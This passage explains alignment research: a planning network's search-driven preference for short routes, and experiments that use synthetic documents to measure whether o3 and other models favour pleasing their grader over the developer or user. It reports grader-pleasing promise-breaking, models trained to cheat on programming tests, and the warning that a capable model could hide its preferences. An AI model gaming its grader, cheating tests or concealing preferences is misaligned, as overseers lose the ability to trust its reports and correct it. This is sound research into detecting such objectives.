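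The network still tends to take shorter routes. It extends its plans a few squares at a time and takes the first route that connects a box to a target, which is usually the shorter one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. Its ordinary behaviour suggests that its objective includes route length, but the objective read from the channels does not.

This is a real example of the commenter's difficulty in separating goal from search. Replacing the values in the channels would not remove the preference for short routes, because that preference comes from how the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference from the training reward benign, and say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

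### Changing what a model believes

In larger models, where nobody has located g, researchers can keep the goal fixed and change the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues used this method to test whether o3 would break a promise in order to please its grader, the process that scores its outputs. They changed its beliefs with synthetic documents because a model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or treat the claim as a test.

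Their first attempt changed beliefs about one party at a time, and it failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents about what EU law supposedly required, it inferred that the leadership would want the same. So they set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers an option and the developer opposes it, and another copy learns the reverse. Each copy reads roughly 4,600 documents about each party. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies choose the option, the measure is

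Δ = ln( R₁/(1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂/(1 − R₂) )

A positive Δ means the grader has more influence than the developer. In the promise-breaking test, Δ is about 4.2 for the late version of o3 and about 0.7 for the earlier one.

We can see what Δ measures by imagining a model that chooses like the Boltzmann mouse. Suppose the grader's approval adds w_G to an option's score, the developer's approval adds w_D, and everything else adds c. The logarithm of the odds is c + w_G − w_D for the first copy and c − w_G + w_D for the second, so

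Δ = 2(w_G − w_D)

For the late version of o3, the difference between the weights is then about 2.1. The weights might be 2.1 for the grader and 0 for the developer, or 5 and 2.9. Both pairs fit the same Δ, and we can't learn what is in c from either. Measuring the distance would require scores for the outputs themselves, including the influence of any party or goal that the experiment left out.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, when the grader and the user disagreed about a point of coding style, the grader-pleasing model's rates differed by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards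 the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, which produced the weakest new preference of the three in a model that already favoured the grader. Even so, a model's Δ may not show which party it was trained to please.

Changes in Δ between versions of a model are more reliable than single values, because flaws in the documents should affect every version in the same way. The researchers tested four versions of o3 from one training run, using three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence rose during training relative to that of the user, the developer and EU law, while the balance among those three changed little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

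Models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also became more sensitive to the grader. For one choice of style, the average difference in rates rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, which trained both cheating models, had independently judged that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b.

A low Δ is harder to interpret. The model's objective may not include satisfying the grader, or the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task, a failure that was more common in some environments than in others. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a more capable model might recognize that someone has altered its beliefs and hide its preferences. Most of their tests used short programming tasks, so the results may not apply to the long, complex tasks where a misaligned objective could do the most harm.
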